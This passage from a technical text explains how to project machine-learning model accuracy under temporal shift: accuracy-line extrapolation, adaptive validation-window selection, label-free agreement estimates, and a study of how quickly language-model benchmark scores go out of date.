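| Cutoff | Model G | Model H | Model J | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90% → 86% | 86% → 82% | 78% → 75% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 2023 | 91% → 86% | 87% → 83% | 79% → 76% | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 2024 | 92% → 89% | 88% → 85% | 80% → 78% | 0.81 | 0.09 |

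The average slope is 0.77 and the average intercept is 0.10. Suppose a new model, trained only once, gets 95% on held-out data from 2025, which is 1.64 on the probit scale. The projection for 2026 is 0.77 × 1.64 + 0.10 = 1.36, or about 91%. Using each year's line separately gives 90% to 92%, which roughly indicates how much the projection depends on the year. Three models per line are too few in practice, and if the new model scores higher than all the others, the projection also extrapolates beyond the data used to fit the line.

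The projection assumes that 2026 will differ from 2025 about as much as each past year differed from the one before, and that it will be about as hard as those years. A sudden change, like the one in the drug-discovery data, breaks this assumption. The projection also assumes that the new model follows the same line as the models used to fit it, which may be false if its pretraining included later data. And a line fitted at a gap of one year can't reliably predict accuracy at a gap of five, because the slope can change with the gap.

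Some evidence supports the assumption of steady change. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* measured how much the data in the TabReD datasets differ between dates. The difference depended mostly on the time between the dates, together with weekly and yearly cycles. But a steady change in the data does not guarantee a steady loss of accuracy. If the data has yearly cycles, the past cutoffs should fall at the same time of year as the real one.

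### How much recent data to use

Recent validation data resemble the future most, but there are fewer of them. Suppose a model's true accuracy is about 80% and falls by half a point a month, and the user can label 100 examples each month. Measured accuracy averaged over the last k months has a random error of about 4/√k points and overestimates current accuracy by 0.25 × (k − 1) points, because it includes earlier months, when the model was more accurate.

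| Window | Random error | Error from old data | Combined (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 5 months | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

A window of about five months is best here, but finding it required knowing the speed of the drift. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a rule that doesn't need this. Let μ̂(k) be the model's average loss over the last k periods, which contain B examples in total. The margin for random error is

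ψ̂(k) = v̂ √(2 log(2/δ) / B) + 8M log(2/δ) / (3(B − 1)),

where v̂ is the standard deviation of the losses in the window, M is the range of possible losses and δ sets how cautious the margin is. The estimate of staleness compares the window with every shorter one:

φ̂(k) = the largest value, over all i ≤ k, of |μ̂(k) − μ̂(i)| − ψ̂(k) − ψ̂(i), or 0 if that is negative.

The user chooses the window length k with the smallest sum of estimated staleness, φ̂(k), and margin for random error, ψ̂(k). For example, suppose a model's error rate averages 16% over the last 12 months and 24% over the last two, with margins of 2 and 3 points. The averages differ by 8 points, and random error explains at most 5 of them, so the 12-month window has at least 3 points of staleness. Adding its 2-point margin gives a total of at least 5. The two-month window is the better choice if it shows no staleness, because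 its total is then 3.

With high probability, the error of the rule's estimate is at most a constant times a logarithmic factor times the smallest value of φ(k) + ψ(k) over all window lengths k. Here φ(k) is the true staleness, the largest difference between the average loss now and in any period of the window, and ψ(k) is the true margin. The rule therefore does nearly as well as a user who knew the drift in advance. If the loss drifts by at most Δ per period and there is one example per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error is proportional to Δ^(1/3). For example, if the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error is half as large.

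To choose between two models, Han and colleagues apply the same rule to the difference between the models' losses on each example. This is better than estimating each model's loss separately, because drift that hurts both models equally cancels out. To choose among m > 2 models, they run a knockout tournament, which takes m − 1 comparisons.

The tournament's guarantee is narrower, covering only predictions of a bounded number, scored by squared error, when the distribution of inputs stays fixed. That excludes covariate shift, which seems to account for almost all of the drift in the satellite images.

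Han and colleagues tested the tournament against fixed windows on two real tasks. In one, the candidates estimated the weekly share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, with only five validation papers a week. In the other, they predicted monthly apartment prices in Dubai. Lower numbers are better.

| Validation window in periods | Preprints, error × 1,000 | Apartment prices, squared error |
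|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 (all past data) | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Chosen by the rule | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The rule avoided the bad choices on both tasks, though it was not the best on either. No single fixed window was best on both. Han and colleagues set M to 0 in these experiments, which removes the second term of the margin, so their guarantee does not strictly apply to the version they tested. The method estimates a model's current loss, not its future loss, so a user who won't retrain for a year still has to allow for a year of decay.

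### Estimates without future labels

Labels for recent data often arrive late or cost a lot, while the inputs are available at once. The agreement line that Baek and colleagues found on the satellite images can be fitted without labels, and its slope is almost the same as that of the accuracy line. If the intercepts also match, a user can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy. For example, suppose many pairs of networks give a line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.2 on the probit scale. A network with 85% accuracy on past data (1.036 on that scale) then has a predicted value of 0.9 × 1.036 − 0.2 = 0.73 on the new data, or 77% accuracy.

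The estimate fails under concept shift. In the relabelling case of the "attack" example, the titles stay the same, so any two classifiers would agree exactly as often as before. The estimate would show no loss, although the keyword rule loses 12 points. Every method that uses the new inputs without their labels, including reweighting, is unable to detect this kind of loss.

Agreement can also mislead under pure covariate shift if the models all make the same mistake. For example, if a new kind of building appears and every network labels it a park, agreement stays high while accuracy falls. Scatter around the agreement line is a warning sign, but a tight fit does not rule out either problem. A small labelled sample is a useful check. With 200 recent examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 3 points, small enough to detect a 12-point loss.

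### How quickly an evaluation goes out of date

In-distribution accuracy is hard to define for large language models. Their training text comes from many years and sources, users usually can't hold out a random part of it, and a benchmark score often averages over questions from very different dates. Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the training period and forecasting a fixed model's score on the next year or month of a benchmark from its scores on earlier periods.

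Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models. Thirteen are language models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and the other six are the Qwen3 models again, in versions that reason at length before answering. The 12 datasets, which include Wild-Time's arXiv titles, have between 4,067 and about 2 million examples, dated from 1999 to 2025. The tasks include answering biomedical and financial questions, classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating software vulnerabilities. The team also tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, on two of the datasets. Both did worse on more recent papers in a citation task and better on more recent news in a question-answering task.

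In both directions, older scores predicted the next year's score less accurately. This was also true for the 19 open models, where the error grew steadily as the score aged from one year to eight. With monthly scores, the error grew smoothly over 48 months, and large errors grew most. LiveCodeBench is a collection of dated programming problems with published results for 28 models. After similar models were grouped together, the average error on it was 8.2 points with a one-month-old score and 18.7 points with a twelve-month-old one.

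The next table gives the average error of several ways to predict the next score, in points out of 100.

| Prediction | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Exponential smoothing is a weighted average that gives less weight to older scores, and Chronos-2 is a pretrained time-series forecasting model. The results fit the trade-off between random error and staleness. Averaging all past scores uses the longest possible window, and taking only the latest score uses the shortest. Smoothing beats both on the monthly data, where single scores are noisy, but the latest score is best on LiveCodeBench, where scores change quickly.

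The latest monthly score did not help Thomas and colleagues pick the best model, because most of its advantage over the average of all past scores came from errors common to all the models. Without those errors, its advantage fell from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3% and picked the best model more often. With yearly data, both methods led to better choices and roughly halved the share of cases where the chosen model was more than 2 points worse than the best one.

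The ranking of models reversed most clearly on the arXiv titles. For each of the 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average score over all earlier years, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in 10 of those 11. Llama's lead on the oldest titles must have been large enough to outweigh the many later years in which it was behind.

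Old evaluations can also mislead developers. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models on either all web text up to a cutoff or only the last five years of it, then used past evaluations to predict which would do better the following year. The latest yearly evaluation gave the right prediction in 97% of cases. On general web text, a five-year-old evaluation did so in 51%, about chance, but on medical and scientific text the age of the evaluation made little difference.

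These results mostly concern the dates of the test examples, not the aging of models. The open models appeared in 2024 and 2025 and the arXiv titles end in 2022, so most of the "future" examples are older than the models, which may have trained on some of them. LiveCodeBench allows a stricter test because some of its problems are newer than the models' training data. When Thomas and colleagues predicted only months after each model's training cutoff, using only scores from after that cutoff, the latest score still had 39% lower error than the average of past scores. That test covers at most twelve target months of programming problems.
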